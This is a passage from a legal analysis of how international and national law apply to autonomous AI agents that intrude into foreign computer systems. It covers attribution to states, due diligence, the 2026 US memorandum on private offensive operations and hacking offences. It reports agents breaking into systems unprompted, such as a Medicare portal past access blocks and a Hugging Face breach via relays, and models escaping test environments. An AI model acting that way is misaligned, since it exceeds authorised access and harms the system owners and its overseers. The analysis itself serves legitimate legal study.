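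With human contractors, the motive often shows which acts were private. But an agent can do things that help neither the mission nor the company, as when agents turned a German wiki into a message board. A state could plausibly argue that such conduct clearly went beyond a mission to disable a gang's servers. This defence would be weaker under Articles 5 and 7, because the company was still running the agent in its official role.

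In the campaign that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, a state-backed group used a foreign company's model. If the group was a unit of a Chinese ministry, Article 4 applies. If it consisted of hired hackers, China is responsible only for the intrusions it ordered or effectively controlled. The term "state-sponsored" could describe either kind of group, or one that China only funded. The United States is not responsible merely because an American company made the model. Anthropic could close the group's accounts because it controlled its own product, but that did not give the United States control over the group.

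The last case is a private user, such as the one in Lisbon whose agent breaks into the ferry company's staff page. The break-in is not Portugal's act, even if the user is Portuguese and wants to help the country. It could be Portugal's act if Portugal had instructed the user, for example by recruiting volunteers to respond to a cyberattack. Without such a link, Portugal could be responsible only for failing to prevent the break-in, if it had a duty to do so.

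### The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the agreements helped make it possible for the Pentagon to use the companies' models in classified systems, including top secret ones. In June there were reports that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to use its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations.

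If the NSA runs Mythos against a foreign network, the operation is an act of the United States under Article 4. If Anthropic's engineers run the agent on the NSA's orders, their conduct is also an act of the United States, under Article 8. But supplying the government does not make the rest of a company's work an act of the state. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal only weeks after the Pentagon announced the agreement, so Australia could reasonably have asked whether the two were connected. The agreement alone would not have been enough to attribute the experiment to the United States, because attribution would require evidence that officials had ordered or controlled it.

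### Private companies and the August 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed a memorandum on 12 August 2026 that brings private companies much closer to the state, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). The memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), creates a programme in which vetted American companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. In surveillance operations, the companies secretly enter computers without the owner's permission to collect information. In effects operations, they manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or data. Just Security notes that the memorandum does not exclude AI agents.

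Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, run the programme. They must review every proposed operation, and a company may not act without their "written approval and direction". They may not approve operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force. Each company signs a contract with one of the two departments and may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks the contract.

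Operations approved in this way would almost certainly be acts of the United States under Article 8, because written direction for each operation is the kind of instruction the court required in *Bosnian Genocide*. Article 5 might also apply. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) presents the programme as federal law enforcement with private help, and law enforcement is a governmental function. But it is less clear that a presidential memorandum and a contract empower the companies by law, especially since the companies are supposed to act under the government's authority and not their own.

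The United States would find it hard to deny responsibility. Its computer-crime statute generally forbids breaking into other people's computers but exempts lawfully authorised activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The White House ties the companies' compliance with the statute to their acting under the government's "control and oversight". The argument that protects a company from prosecution at home is therefore also evidence for attributing its operation to the United States.

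Suppose the directors approve an operation against a gang's server in Brazil, and the company's agent then disrupts a clinic's server in Chile. If the disruption was incidental to the approved operation, Chile could treat it as an American act. A company that discovers an operation has exceeded its limits must stop and notify the government, but stopping would not undo what had already happened. The memorandum's examples are all accidental operations against Americans or American systems, although its wording could cover others. The clinic might also get nothing from the company's bond, because the memorandum gives outsiders no enforceable rights against the United States.

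A company in the programme can also do work that is not attributable to the United States, such as collecting information about threats from its commercial customers, proposing operations and defending its own network. It would also probably be acting for itself if it attacked a gang without approval. The contract alone does not change this. Haataja, drawing on work about private military companies, lists facts that help to show state control, such as the state selecting, financing and planning the particular operation, or supplying the equipment. A contract that leaves these choices to the company is weak evidence of control, and a licence to sell or use a model is weaker still because it contains no order to enter a network.

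The companies may also target a group that is working for another state. A group qualifies as a target unless it is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under a foreign government's direction, and American officials must assume that neither is true unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Other governments do not have to accept this assumption. Under Article 8, an operation counts as a state's own if hackers carry it out under that state's effective control, even if they usually steal for themselves. An American company might therefore disrupt what is legally another state's operation.

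Much depends on how the programme works in practice. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an American think tank commentary, finds that the memorandum lacks details that could decide whether it succeeds. The directors had until 11 October to write operating procedures, and some of the rules are in a classified annex. Attribution is easy if an approval names one server, but an approval that lets an agent pursue a gang wherever it goes raises the old disagreement about the scope of an operation.

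### Proving who was responsible

A state that suffers an intrusion must prove the facts these rules require. The GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a report by European and Chinese experts, distinguishes technical and legal attribution from political attribution, which is a government's decision to blame someone. Only legal attribution can establish that a state committed a wrongful act.

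Technical evidence can support a legal case but may not be enough on its own. According to the Tallinn Manual, tracing an operation to government computers is usually insufficient, since somebody else may have taken them over. The evidence is stronger when several independent clues agree. Malik and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, malware that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017. When American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over it in 2020, they relied partly on reused code and on infrastructure that overlapped with an earlier intrusion.

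The same paper treats what it calls operational attribution as complete only when a record shows which unit or commander authorised the system. No such record is public for Stuxnet. The paper's standard is higher than that of Article 4, under which a victim has to show only that some organ of the state ran the operation, not which officer authorised it.

International law has no single standard of proof. The International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for a charge of genocide, and an intrusion into a statistics portal would presumably need less. In *Corfu Channel*, the court accepted that a victim often can't obtain direct evidence from territory under another state's exclusive control. The victim may therefore rely more freely on inferences, provided they leave no room for reasonable doubt. Outside court, governments accuse each other on whatever evidence satisfies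 them, and Britain maintains that governments have no legal duty to publish that evidence.

An AI agent's developer often holds the best evidence. The target's server logs show which requests arrived and which files left, but the developer's logs may also show whose account ran the agent, what task the user set and which steps the agent chose. Australia had to rely on OpenAI to explain the Medicare intrusion, and the company gave two conflicting explanations.

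If only the developer has the logs, the target state depends for evidence on a foreign company that may itself be liable and whose records the state cannot seize. The logs may also be missing, since Anthropic does not retain some customers' data. Even complete logs may not show who employed the person who instructed the agent.

Shared models could make the other clues less useful. Investigators often recognise a group by its code and habits, but if criminals and intelligence services use the same model, their intrusions may look alike. In August 2026 Taiwan said that its government had been the target of an AI-assisted attack, and Just Security reports that the suspects were linked to China. The Israeli company Dream concluded that the attackers had run their agents through open-source software, which anyone can obtain. Neither finding would be enough to attribute the attack to China under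 Article 8.

When a state runs a model on its own classified systems, the developer may have no logs. The written approvals in the American programme would be excellent proof of instructions, but a foreign government is unlikely to see them. Just Security recommends tamper-proof logs and reports to Congress about AI operations that exceed their limits. Even domestic overseers may have trouble getting such records. Malik and colleagues examined six countries' legislative oversight bodies and found that at most one could lawfully receive notice of a particular ongoing operation.

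A court could ask the accused state for its logs, but a refusal might not help the victim much. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, and the court drew no conclusion against it from the refusal.

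## Must a state stop agents that operate from its territory?

Many governments hold that a state must take reasonable steps to stop a seriously harmful cyber operation on its territory once it knows about the operation, even if a private company is behind it. Lawyers call this the duty of due diligence. Britain, Israel and New Zealand doubt or deny that it binds states online, and the United States accepts only a narrow version. On the public facts, the United States probably did not breach the duty in the Medicare case. The harm was minor, and there is no sign that officials in Washington knew about the intrusion while they could still have stopped it.

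Under the principle of due diligence, a state can be responsible for its own failure to act even when it is not responsible for what a private company's agent did.

### From the Corfu Channel to the Tallinn Manual

In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania must have known about the minefield and did nothing to warn the ships. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines. It said a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. It also said that control over territory does not in itself prove that a state knew, or ought to have known, what was happening there. The judges inferred Albania's knowledge from other evidence, including its close watch on the channel.

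The *Trail Smelter* arbitration (1941) is a better parallel to a company's stray agent. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada had damaged farmland in the United States. According to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause significant injury in another state. In the Tehran embassy case, the occupiers were also private people at first. Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy even before its leaders adopted the occupation, because it knew of the danger and could have acted.

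Rules 6 and 7 of Tallinn Manual 2.0 apply the duty to cyber operations. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence to keep its territory, and cyber infrastructure under its control, from being used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires it to take all feasible measures to end such operations. The manual does not interpret these rules as a general duty to prevent operations.

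UN diplomats have been more cautious. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts by computer, but called this a voluntary norm. A second group explained in 2021 that a state should take reasonable and feasible steps once it is aware of such an act or has been notified of it in good faith, but need not monitor everything on its networks.

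The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025 and debated a first report by its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, in July 2026. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) called due diligence one of the most complex issues in contemporary international law. The Commission has no draft text yet, so governments' statements remain the best guide.

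### Which governments accept the duty

CCDCOE's *Due diligence* lists twelve states that treat due diligence as a binding duty online: Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The positions of Austria, Costa Rica, Denmark, Ireland, Romania and the African Union suggest the same view. Estonia argues that without the duty, international law would leave injured states defenceless, particularly when they cannot prove that another state was behind an attack. Japan and Norway also see the duty as a way to hold a state responsible when an attack cannot be attributed to it.

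Australia's place on the list is less clear than the others' because it says that a state "should take reasonable steps" if it is aware of an internationally wrongful act from its territory and able to end it. Diplomats usually use "should" for recommendations, whereas Ireland writes of what international law "requires".

Britain argues that states would not have called the UN norm non-binding if a binding rule already existed, and that there is too little state practice to support a specific rule for cyberspace. Yet Britain won the *Corfu Channel* case on the principle that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. Canada has not decided whether the duty is binding, but says that agreement on a voluntary norm doesn't rule out a legal one. New Zealand is "not yet convinced" that a rule exists, and Singapore wants other states to clarify what it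 would require.

A more substantial objection, from Israel, is that much of the modern law on due diligence concerns the environment, where a government typically controls or at least oversees the source of the harm, such as a power plant. Cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised, and in Israel's view states cooperate there voluntarily, mainly through their computer emergency teams. The objection is weaker for the most advanced AI agents, because a small number of companies train them in very large data centres, which a government can find and regulate much as it would a power plant. It remains a good objection for models with published weights, which anybody can run.

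The United States says it has not found the state practice or legal belief needed to establish a general obligation. But it then says that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". It does not explain what makes those steps mandatory if there is no general rule. A foreign government would still quote that statement to Washington.

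Lawyers also dispute whether due diligence is a single duty. *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) describes a patchwork of protective obligations. On another view, due diligence is only a standard of care within particular rules, such as those on pollution or embassies, and cannot create an obligation where no such rule exists. *Corfu Channel* is hard to reconcile with that view because the court stated the duty in general terms.

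The table below covers governments whose positions differ in ways that matter for agents.

| Government | Binding online? | Knowledge required | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Yes | Knew or should have known | No minimum stated |
| Austria | Yes | Knew or should have known | No minimum stated |
| Netherlands | Yes | Knew or should have known | Sufficiently serious, but not necessarily physical |
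| Norway | Yes | Knew or should have known | Serious adverse consequences |
| Australia | Probably | Aware of the act | No separate minimum, but the act must be internationally wrongful |
| Canada | Undecided | Knowledge, judged in the circumstances | Significant harmful effects |
| New Zealand | Not convinced | Actual knowledge, if there is a duty | Not stated |
| United States | Only after notification | Notification | "Harmful activity" |
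| United Kingdom | No specific rule | Not stated | Not stated |
| Israel | No | Not stated | Not stated |

### What a state has to know

A government rarely knows what a company's agent is doing abroad, and the company may not know either. OpenAI learned only a week later that its agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Even when a developer knows, its knowledge is not automatically attributed to the government, for the same reason that its acts are not.

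Most governments that accept the duty extend it to operations a state should have known about. Norway says this test is more likely to be met if the operation used publicly known and easily detected malware. The test is harder to apply to agents, because they can improvise an attack from ordinary web requests, which look much like the rest of the traffic leaving a data centre. So a government will usually learn of a particular intrusion only if the developer or the victim reports it, and the victim may not have noticed it, as Australia had not.

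It is easier to show that a government knew agents sometimes break into computers than that it knew one was inside a Medicare portal, but in *Corfu Channel* Albania's knowledge concerned a particular minefield. Ireland would require a state to act on an "identifiable risk", though its example is a risk that people within the state's jurisdiction "intend" to conduct harmful activities, and nobody in the Medicare case intended to. Ireland also admits that governments have no shared understanding of when "ought to have known" is enough.

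The duty of due diligence depends on what the territorial state knew and did. None of the national positions requires proof that whoever ran the operation meant to cause harm. Irish officials, for example, could know about a runaway agent and ignore it even if nobody had intended the damage. The policy paper *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* is therefore wrong to maintain that due diligence depends on identifiable human intent and so is undermined by autonomous agents.

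### How much harm, and to which right?

The Netherlands, Norway, Denmark, Romania and the Czech Republic limit the duty to operations with serious consequences. Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions. The Czech Republic includes serious non-physical harm, such as harm to medical facilities. An agent that shut down a hospital's records would probably meet these tests, whereas one that read a portal's configuration files would not.

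If one developer's agents made a thousand minor intrusions into Australian sites in a year, none might be serious enough on its own to require the state to act. Kreuzer (2024) argues in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* that cumulative harm should count. That seems right where the intrusions have a common cause that the state could address, such as one company's testing practices, but few governments have said whether they agree.

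The operation must also affect a right of the target state. Governments clearly intend the duty to cover operations by private actors. Germany and France apply it to non-state actors, and Switzerland says that it applies "in particular" to private individuals such as hackers. Read literally, however, a duty to stop "internationally wrongful acts" might never apply to OpenAI's agent, because on the usual view only states can violate sovereignty.

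A sensible test is whether the operation would have violated the target's rights if a state had carried it out. But states disagree about sovereignty, so they would apply this test differently. The duty could cover a company's entry into the Medicare portal under the African Union's position, but probably not under the German or Canadian one. Even if Britain accepted due diligence, the duty would cover very few accidental intrusions under its view of sovereignty.

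Costa Rica also recognises a duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, whether or not the activity causing it violates international law. A victim would only have to show that the harm was significant. Costa Rica extends this duty to non-physical harm caused through computers, which is further than most governments have gone.

### Capacity and reasonable measures

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so a state that takes reasonable steps has complied even if they fail. What is reasonable depends on what the state can do. Canada would not expect a state with limited technical means to respond to activity it had failed to detect, but would expect it to respond once it knew.

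The United States could hardly claim to be unable to stop an American company's model. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a June 2026 government export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models and in effect disabled the models for every customer. Export controls are poorly suited to stopping an agent that is already loose. The OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026) describes a proposed law that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or throttle dangerous models. Estonia counts legal capacity as well as technical capacity, so a government that lacks the legal power to stop an agent might have an excuse for a time, but the excuse is weak if it could ask its legislature for that power.

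If an agent had locked the system that pays Medicare benefits, and Australia had alerted the United States while the agent was still running, the United States would, by its own account, have had to take reasonable steps to stop it. A call to OpenAI might have been enough, since the company could switch the model off, whereas stopping a criminal gang is normally much harder.

If the agent has already finished, there may be nothing to stop. Canada limits the duty to ongoing or imminent activity. Austria would still require the state to at least inform the injured state. Costa Rica gives notification as an example of diligent behaviour, and the Czech Republic says that the duty "might" include it. Italy thinks states should share information but have no general obligation to do so. Kreuzer sees only the beginnings of a duty to notify, because states have been reluctant to commit themselves.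 If the agent has copied passwords, a warning may be the most useful step left, since the victim can change them.

### Stopping and preventing

A duty to stop known operations lets a state wait until something goes wrong. It works better against a ransomware campaign that lasts for weeks than against an agent that can break in, take files and move on to its next task before anybody notices. A duty to prevent such operations would apply earlier, and might require a government to make developers test their agents, confine them during training and keep usable logs.

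Support for such a duty is patchy. Norway finds no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations. The African Union speaks of preventing as well as halting wrongful acts, but only those that a state knows or should know about. Austria expects every state to maintain at least a minimum capacity to act, and it allows the standard to change with new technology and risk assessments. The standard could therefore become more demanding as governments learn more about agents.

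According to a 2025 Just Security article, states arguably have to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory. This duty would be broad, covering malfunctions as well as misuse, and harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as to states. The article concedes that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, and that agents may be unpredictable. This objection is weaker now than in 2025, because a year of reported break-ins has made such harm easier to foresee.

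The closest model for a preventive duty is the International Law Commission's 2001 text on hazardous activities, under which states should take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm or at least reduce the risk. But the Commission wrote it for activities with physical consequences, such as running a chemical plant. A government could reasonably borrow its approach for AI laboratories, although it is harder to argue that international law already requires governments to do so.

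### What Washington knew about the Medicare agent

The US government knew a good deal about what AI models could do before the intrusion on 18 June (US time). In 2025 its AI testing centre, CAISI, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a secondary summary, reports that an attack using these flaws got past the agent's protections about half the time. In late April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff classified briefings that covered what their newest models meant for the security of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

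Officials therefore had reason to fear that people would use models to break into computers or hijack other people's agents. It is less clear whether they had reason to expect an agent to break in on its own while looking for a statistic. Anthropic's agents had entered three organisations' systems since April, but PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* reports that the company found this in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure in July.

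The Hugging Face breach put the US government on notice of the wider problem. Someone alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before disclosing the breach publicly on 21 July, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI Says AI Software Breached Security, Hacked Tech Firm*. Two days later, a White House official told journalists that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, was monitoring the situation (Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026)). In August, former officials warned that agents could accidentally intrude into government systems (DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026)).

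It is not publicly known when American officials learned of the Medicare intrusion itself. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August, four weeks before it wrote to Australia. If OpenAI told American officials then, Austria's version of the duty would have required them to warn Australia. The Dutch, Danish and Norwegian versions would probably have required nothing, because the consequences were too minor. The African Union's version would have required officials to make sure the intrusion was over, but it does not expressly require a warning.

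Officials almost certainly could not have been expected to know about the intrusion in June. By late July, a careful government might have asked OpenAI and its competitors whether their agents had entered any other systems, including foreign ones. Asking would have taken little effort, because OpenAI was already searching its records. Failing to ask might count against the United States if the undiscovered intrusion had been serious, but it would not have changed the result in this case under most governments' tests.

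The United States also complied with its own narrower standard. Australia had not detected the intrusion, so it could not notify the United States, and by September there was no known activity left to address.

### Access to models before release

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which the US government can test companies' most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The framework might seem to strengthen the argument that the government should have known what OpenAI's agents would do.

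The White House framework adds little to the analysis of the June intrusion. The White House was still developing it after the intrusion, and officials briefed the companies on the finished version only on 4 August, according to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI agents covert cooperation*. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that entered the Medicare portal, so a review tied to release might never have covered it. The framework also tests models' cybersecurity capabilities, and such tests can show that a model is able to exploit a flaw but not what it will do during a particular training run.

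Future cases could be different. Suppose US government testers find that a model often leaves its test environment, and the developer runs it with open internet access the following week. If the model then disables a foreign hospital, the United States will have difficulty calling the risk unforeseeable. Choosing not to test would give a government only limited protection under a duty that covers what it should have known, and testing would at least give it a chance to prevent the harm.

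### Would a reporting law have helped?

Three American states have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to state authorities: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Only California's was in force in June 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the trade publication The Paypers.

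All three laws define a critical safety incident the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce it, and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

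Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face breach met all these conditions. The Medicare intrusion was less serious and is even less likely to meet them. It injured nobody, and although the agent got around Australia's blocks, OpenAI has not described it as deceiving the company itself.

If a broader legal definition had covered the intrusion and OpenAI had discovered it no earlier than 12 August, the reporting deadline would have fallen on 15 August in New York and 27 August in California, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to a state agency and might have contained little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models.

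International law treats the authorities of a federal country's states as organs of that country. Australia could therefore argue that a report to a California agency gave the United States knowledge. The argument is plausible but untested for due diligence, and a court would probably also consider whether the agency had any power to act. The drawback is that the United States could become responsible for failing to act on information that its federal government never received.

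The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident is broader than California's in some respects, and includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition probably would not cover an agent reading files in an Australian statistics portal. The Act also generally exempts models used only for research before they reach the market, so it might not apply to an experimental model.

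None of these AI laws requires a developer or a regulator to notify a foreign victim. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with authorities in other countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements, but does not require it. Arnold and Llerena want the United States and its close allies to share selected information about incidents. A legal duty to pass on reports of foreign intrusions would be an easy way for the United States to do what Austria and Costa Rica already expect of a diligent state.

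### States that host the servers or carry the traffic

An agent may use computers in countries that have no connection to its developer or target. The agent that broke into Hugging Face first went through a customer's exposed connection point at Modal, a cloud company. *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that the agent accessed four accounts on four outside services, and used one to relay traffic and another to store data.

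If the relay had been in Frankfurt, Germany could have owed the victim's state a duty of due diligence, even though the developer was American. Norway considers it irrelevant whether the people behind an operation are on a state's territory or only use computers there. As an example of the duty, the Netherlands describes asking another country to shut down servers used in an attack, whether or not anyone has proved who is responsible. The duty would have applied only if Germany knew or had reason to know about the relay, and generally only if the harm was serious.

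Shutting down the relay might not achieve much, because the agent could rent or break into another one. The state where the model runs can usually do more, because the agent stops without the model. If an American company runs its model in a Norwegian data centre, the United States has authority over the company and Norway has authority over the machines, so both could owe the duty. Ireland expressly applies the duty to operations by people within a state's jurisdiction as well as to those from its territory.

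States that only carry the traffic have the weakest connection to an agent's operation. The African Union, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic extend the duty to operations that pass through a state. But a country whose cables carry a few encrypted requests from Virginia to Canberra cannot tell an intrusion from ordinary web traffic. Even after a warning, it might be unable to block the agent without blocking many other people, and the traffic could take another route. A reasonable state in that position would often only pass on the warning.

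### Surveillance and poorer states

A duty to know what happens on a country's networks could encourage its government to watch everyone who uses them. Austria, Norway, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic accept due diligence but say it does not require general monitoring. Austria and the Czech Republic add that a state's measures must respect human rights.

These assurances about monitoring only partly solve the problem, because a government that fears liability for what it "should have known" still has a reason to collect more information. New Zealand would require actual knowledge if the duty existed, which reduces that incentive but gives governments a reason to avoid finding out.

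Large developers can review their own test records for intrusions by their agents and report what they find, which protects privacy better than having the government read network traffic. Records of customers' agents are more sensitive because they also contain the customers' requests. A law could limit reports to confirmed intrusions and leave out the user's identity unless investigators obtained a court order. These reports would not cover agents that people run on their own computers using published models, and monitoring those agents would raise most of the same privacy concerns as reading traffic.

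The other worry is that poorer states would have to meet a standard written for rich ones. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rethinking the Territorial Tort Exception in the Age of Proxy States* observes that attackers already route operations through countries with weak infrastructure. Victims then struggle to prove that those countries knew about them. Most governments respond by adjusting the duty to a state's resources. The African Union accepts the duty on this basis and asks for more help with training and technology, which suggests that its members worry more about attacks from other states' networks than about liability for attacks from their own.

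Austria's standard is stricter, since it starts from what one could expect of an average "good government" and requires some minimum infrastructure. The more allowance the law makes for weak states, the less it protects victims of attacks that pass through them. This trade-off matters less for agents from large AI laboratories, because most of those laboratories are in the United States and China, which have ample means to supervise them. The trade-off will be harder to avoid as capable models with published weights spread to countries that cannot police them.

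## Which country's law reaches the people behind an agent?

A country can usually apply its computer-crime law to people abroad whose agent breaks into a computer on its territory. Convicting them is much harder if the agent broke in on its own, because the basic hacking offences in Australia, Britain, the United States and Germany all require a person to have intended the access. A civil claim by the victims has a better chance of succeeding. The target country normally needs the home country's help to arrest a suspect or force a laboratory to hand over its records.

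### Four national offences

When an agent gets past an access control, its conduct fits four offences, which come from Part 10.7 of Australia's *Criminal Code Act 1995*, Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and Germany's Criminal Code.

| Country and section | What the person does | Link to the country | Mental element | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
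| Australia, 478.1 | Causes unauthorised access to, or modification of, data behind an access control | Conduct in Australia, a result there, or an Australian defendant | Intends the access or modification and knows it is unauthorised | 2 years |
| Britain, 1 | Causes a computer to perform a function in order to gain unauthorised access | The defendant or the target computer is in the country | Intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised | 2 years |
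| United States, 1030(a)(2) | Accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information | The computer is used in, or affects, interstate or foreign commerce or communication | Intends the access | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| Germany, 202a | Gains access to specially protected data by overcoming the protection | The act or its result occurs in Germany | Intent, which includes accepting a possible result | 3 years |

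The Australian offence covers people who acted entirely from another country if their conduct had a result in Australia, according to *15.1 Extended Geographical Jurisdiction Category A* in the Attorney-General's Department's guide for practitioners. A foreign defendant may have a defence if the conduct is not a crime where it happened, but that would rarely help someone in the United States, which has a similar offence. The Attorney-General must also consent before prosecutors charge a foreigner over conduct entirely in another country.

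British law requires a "significant link" between the offence and the part of the United Kingdom where the trial takes place. A target computer located there is enough. The offence does not require successful access, so a person who makes a computer send a login request, intending to gain unauthorised access, commits it even if the login fails.

The American statute covers foreigners who attack American computers, and since 2001 it has expressly included computers abroad whose use affects American commerce or communication. Prosecutors in California could therefore charge a laboratory's staff over an intrusion into a computer in Canberra without waiting for Australia to act. German prosecutors can generally treat access to a server in Germany as a result that occurred in Germany, which brings the offence under German law, but they need either a complaint from the victim or a special public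 interest in the case.

### No person chose the target

The Medicare intrusion satisfies much of the Australian offence. OpenAI's staff started the run and gave the agent internet access. Under the Criminal Code, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes to it", so starting the run probably qualifies. Access includes copying data and running a program. Modification includes adding data, so even the small test file counts. The agent got past a block to reach internal files without permission, and the result occurred in Australia.

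The case fails on the mental element. The staff who started the run wanted only published statistics, and they did not know that the access was unauthorised because they only learned of it weeks later. A prosecutor cannot use the information the agent had to prove the mental element, because none of the four laws has a rule for attributing a program's information to its operator.

Under section 1(2) of the British Act, the intent need not be directed at any particular program or data, so the fact that nobody chose the Medicare portal is not in itself a defence. A user who tells an agent to break into any hospital it can find has the required intent, even though the agent picks the hospital. In the Medicare case, however, nobody wanted unauthorised access to any system.

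The easiest case is a user who wants the agent to break in. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory on the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, treats the agent as that user's instrument. If a user in Lisbon tells an agent to get into a ferry company's staff page, the law applies much as it would if the user had run an ordinary hacking program.

The Hugging Face break-in comes closer to an offence, because OpenAI had told its models to attack something. A programmer's blog post, *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?* (mortoray, 2026), argues that intent carries over when someone tries to hack one system and ends up in another. That is right for a criminal who breaks into the wrong bank. The argument fails for OpenAI because the British offence requires the *intended* access to be unauthorised. OpenAI had set up a test on its own systems, so the access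 it intended was authorised.

The post also argues that the hacks were a foreseeable result of deliberate design choices, and that this establishes intent. Foreseeability is good evidence of carelessness, but the offences in the table distinguish carelessness from intent. Foreseeability can also be evidence of intent if the result was so likely that the company must have expected it.

Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. The text of all four offences supports this. So do the legal experts in Tucker's (2026) Associated Press report, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, who thought criminal investigations of the 2026 incidents would face an extremely high burden.

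### Recklessness

Prosecutors might try to prove recklessness instead of intent. *5.4 Recklessness*, in the same official guide, explains that people are reckless under the Australian Code if they are aware of a substantial risk and take it without justification. A laboratory that gave a model with strong hacking skills poorly guarded internet access could easily meet that description.

For most of the computer offences, recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. Section 477.2 of the Australian Code, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years, covers a person who modifies data and is reckless about whether this will impair it. No actual impairment is necessary, so even a test file might count, but the person must know that the modification is unauthorised. Section 3 of the British Act covers "causing an act to be done", but it also requires the defendant to know that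 the act is unauthorised. The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that section 3's recklessness test applies when the human did not even know that the agent would act against someone else's system.

American lawyers have been more willing to see a case. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident supports a plausible theory of recklessness under section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, which covers recklessly causing damage. It points out that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and left one link to outside software, and that the models carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days.

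Their theory has the same weakness. The provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers and caused damage. Morris had not meant to cause the damage, but he had written the program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff had not meant their models to leave the test. The case supports holding someone liable for steps they did not individually direct, but it only weakly supports liability where nobody intended the access.

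German law may come closest to covering a reckless laboratory, because its concept of intent includes conditional intent, where a person recognises that a result is possible and accepts it, even reluctantly. A manager who thought "the agent may break into something, and we'll live with that" could have conditional intent. One who seriously trusted the safeguards to hold would only be negligent, and section 202a does not punish negligence. The verdict could therefore depend on a few internal messages that show what the manager thought.

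### Corporate fault and earlier incidents

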